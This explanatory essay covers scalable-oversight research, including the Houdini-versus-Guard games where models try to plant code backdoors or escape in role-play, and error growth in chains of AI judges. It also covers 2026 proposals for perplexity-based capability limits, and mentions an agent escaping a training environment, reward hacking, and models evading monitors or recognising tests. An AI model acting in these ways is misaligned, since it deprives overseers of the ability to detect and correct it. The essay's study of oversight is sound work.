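
### Rating the overseer and the overseen

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much oversight a weaker system can provide. They treated oversight as a game in which one player, the Houdini, tries to misbehave undetected and the other, the Guard, tries to catch it. They had many language models play both roles and gave each model separate Elo ratings as Guard and Houdini.

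They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. They expected a line with a plateau at each end:

- Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small gains make no difference.
- Between the plateaus, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed amount of skill at the game.
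- Above some level, the model already plays as well as the game allows.

All three parts appeared in a simple counting game, in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and once a model had found the winning strategy, further general ability did not improve its play. The upper plateau is another ceiling effect, because two perfect players would have the same rating even if one were far more capable at everything else.

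The researchers then ran four games that more closely resembled real oversight. The last column below gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 Elo points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | What general ability improves | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both roles, but the Guard's more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Judging, but hardly debating | 51.7% |
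| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Mostly the Houdini's role | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI's escape in a role-play | Mostly the Guard's role | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is barely better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing, even though debate looks by far the most promising. More encouragingly, on three of four sets of questions, stronger judges did better when facing the same opponent, but stronger debaters didn't. On the fourth, neither side's performance changed much with general ability.

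The Backdoor Code result is also less alarming than it looks. To win, a Houdini had to add a fault that passed the program's original tests, produced a wrong output on an input of its choice and escaped the Guard's notice. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their faults worked, not because they hid them better. Engels and colleagues say many of these faults would be obvious to people. Real attackers, however, can spread a fault across several files, which might favour the Houdini more.

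### When a chain of overseers helps

The success rates in the table assume that the overseer can use intermediate systems. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

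More steps make each gap smaller, but they also create more opportunities to fail. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on which side the task favours. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The researchers' formula gives these chances of success:

| Steps | Task favours the overseer by 800 points | Task favours neither side |
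|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | Under 0.01% |

Here "favours" refers to two players of equal general ability. A chain helps when an overseer can easily catch an equally capable system, as when checking a proof is much easier than finding it. When neither side has an advantage, each extra step makes oversight less likely to succeed, since even a small gap in ability leaves the overseer with less than an even chance of catching the system.

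The formula assumes that each step is a separate game. As Engels and colleagues acknowledge, their experiments tested only single steps, and in practice errors at one step could increase or reduce errors at the next. They also told models to behave deceptively instead of training them to, so the Houdinis may play differently from a system with its own reasons to deceive.

### How errors grow along the chain

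A chain of judges accumulates errors, as the linking of tests from one school grade to the next does. If each of k links has an independent random error with a standard deviation of s, the errors partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of

s√k.

If every link also has the same bias b, nothing cancels, and the total bias is

bk.

With nine links, and s and b both at 0.1 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, the random errors add up to about 0.3 points and the bias to 0.9. If the ninth system and the starting one were equally good, this bias would lead the judges to conclude that the ninth should win 71 per cent of the time. Even if the bias per link were only a third of the typical random error per link, the two totals would be equal after nine links.

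Repeating the comparisons reduces only the random error. With four times as many verdicts at each link, the total random error would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 points, but the developer's estimate would still be biased by 0.9 points.

The judges in such a chain are likely to share biases, because each has learned partly from the last. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that correlated errors matter more as feedback relies less on independent evidence, and that systems and their evaluators can adapt to one another while real performance stagnates. Even a correlation of 0.2 between the random errors at any two of the nine links raises their total from 0.3 to about 0.48 points.

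Tasks with checkable answers can expose a bias that all the judges share, which comparing neighbouring judges would miss because they would agree. Suppose a developer suspects that the judges overrate confident writing. At each link, she could mix in pairs of answers that a program can check. In half of the pairs, the right answer is written confidently and the wrong one hesitantly, and in the other half it is the reverse. An unbiased judge should do equally well on both halves. If a judge is right 90 per cent of the time on the first half and 80 per cent on the second, the difference would be two standard errors with about 100 pairs in each half.

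These checks work best when the developer runs them at every stage of the chain. If she ran them only at the end, she might find a large bias without knowing which judges to retrain. The checks also have to use tasks that resemble the ones nobody can check. A judge that isn't swayed by tone in arithmetic might still be swayed by it in a policy proposal, where there is less other evidence to judge by. Some answers can be checked later, such as a forecast or the predicted result of a proposed experiment, so a developer can keep a judge's verdicts and grade them when the outcome is known.

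### Why beating people doesn't make a system safe

A system that writes drug orders could choose slightly better than a doctor on 99 orders out of 100 and propose a lethal dose on the hundredth. It would win 99 per cent of comparisons with the doctor. But if the doctor makes a lethal mistake once in 10,000 orders, the system would make lethal mistakes a hundred times as often.

The win rate doesn't show how serious a loss is because it counts every loss the same. It also covers only the work that the judge compares. A model may copy private data to an outside server while writing a program that passes every test, and a grader who sees only the program has no reason to prefer the professional's version.

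Safety therefore needs a fixed standard, as nursing licences do. Such a standard specifies the kind of failure, the conditions and the highest acceptable rate. Engels and colleagues give two examples from other industries: the United States requires aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours, and nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

Showing that a system meets a strict standard takes a lot of evidence. A tester needs about 30,000 representative tasks without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. The acceptable rate also depends on how often the risk recurs. If there is a 1 per cent chance each month of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control after 69 months is about one half.

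These calculations assume that the tester notices every failure. If she misses half of them, she needs twice as many clean results. If she misses all failures of some kind, no number of clean results can rule them out. This is the main difficulty when people can't judge the work unaided, because a system with no recorded failures may be safe or may fail in ways too subtle for them to see.

A safety standard for a system that outperforms people also needs a standard for its overseers. One way to test them is to plant known failures among the real outputs and count how many the overseers find, as in the Backdoor Code game. If they catch 95 of 100 planted failures, the tester can allow for a 5 per cent miss rate among real failures. But this works only if the real failures are no harder to find than the planted ones, and people have trouble inventing failures beyond their understanding. The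 system must also behave the same way during a test as in ordinary use. Where neither condition can be verified, the developer can limit what the system can do so that an undetected failure causes less harm.

### A limit measured against people

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles, which are that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They want the rules to apply to every leading laboratory so that cautious ones don't fall behind. OpenAI had paused training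 of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Their suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that laboratories compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. The model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of

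−log P(the token that actually came next),

and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. He suggests that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

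Perplexity avoids several of the ceilings that affect comparisons with people. The text contains the right answer, so no judge has to understand the model's work, and the score keeps improving as the model predicts better, up to the limit set by the text's own unpredictability. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, which Pachocki lists among the measure's weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

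Perplexity has no human norm group. A loss of 0.7 measures how well a model predicts OpenAI's code, not how far it exceeds people at science, persuasion or hacking. Altman and Brockman's limit is relative to people, so someone would have to work out which loss corresponds to which lead over people. "People" could also mean people with AI assistance, in which case the limit would rise as the assistants improved.

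Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises OpenAI for publishing its figures, releases Anthropic's own and says he is eager to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after this first stage of training, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

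The first problem with a limit on loss is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to a proposed AI speed limit, gives Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's capability index puts them at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The index is a form of linking. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the ECI uses item response theory to place models and benchmarks on one scale, even when models have taken different tests.

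OpenAI's history supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that the capability of open-weight models at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as that of the leading open-weight models (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). On that estimate, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, though Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading laboratories.

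Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make a similar point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, using the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet would predict ordinary text badly. They still consider a limit on perplexity better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

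Comparing laboratories is difficult even when nobody cheats. As Davidmanheim explains, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, one that divides it into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 1.0 per token, and one that divides it into 1,250 has 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. But one company's private code can still be more predictable than another's, so a fair comparison would need a shared text that no laboratory had trained on.

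The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, which is reward hacking on a larger scale. The objection is stronger if pretraining is the only thing limited. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he had already named advances outside pretraining as a weakness.

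Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that a limit should prevent, but they have problems that perplexity avoids. For a capability index, someone has to write and grade new benchmarks that the best models can't already pass. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring is reliable only if the model performs as well as it can, and Pachocki expects future models to become better at recognising tests.

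Enforcement is also unresolved. Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't specify in its post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That is harsh on a first proposal, but a threshold can't stop anyone until it has a number. In reply, Kaplan suggests independent testing and placing outside evaluators inside laboratories. These evaluators could confirm a loss figure in an afternoon, but to confirm that people can still monitor a model, they would have to find out what the monitors miss.
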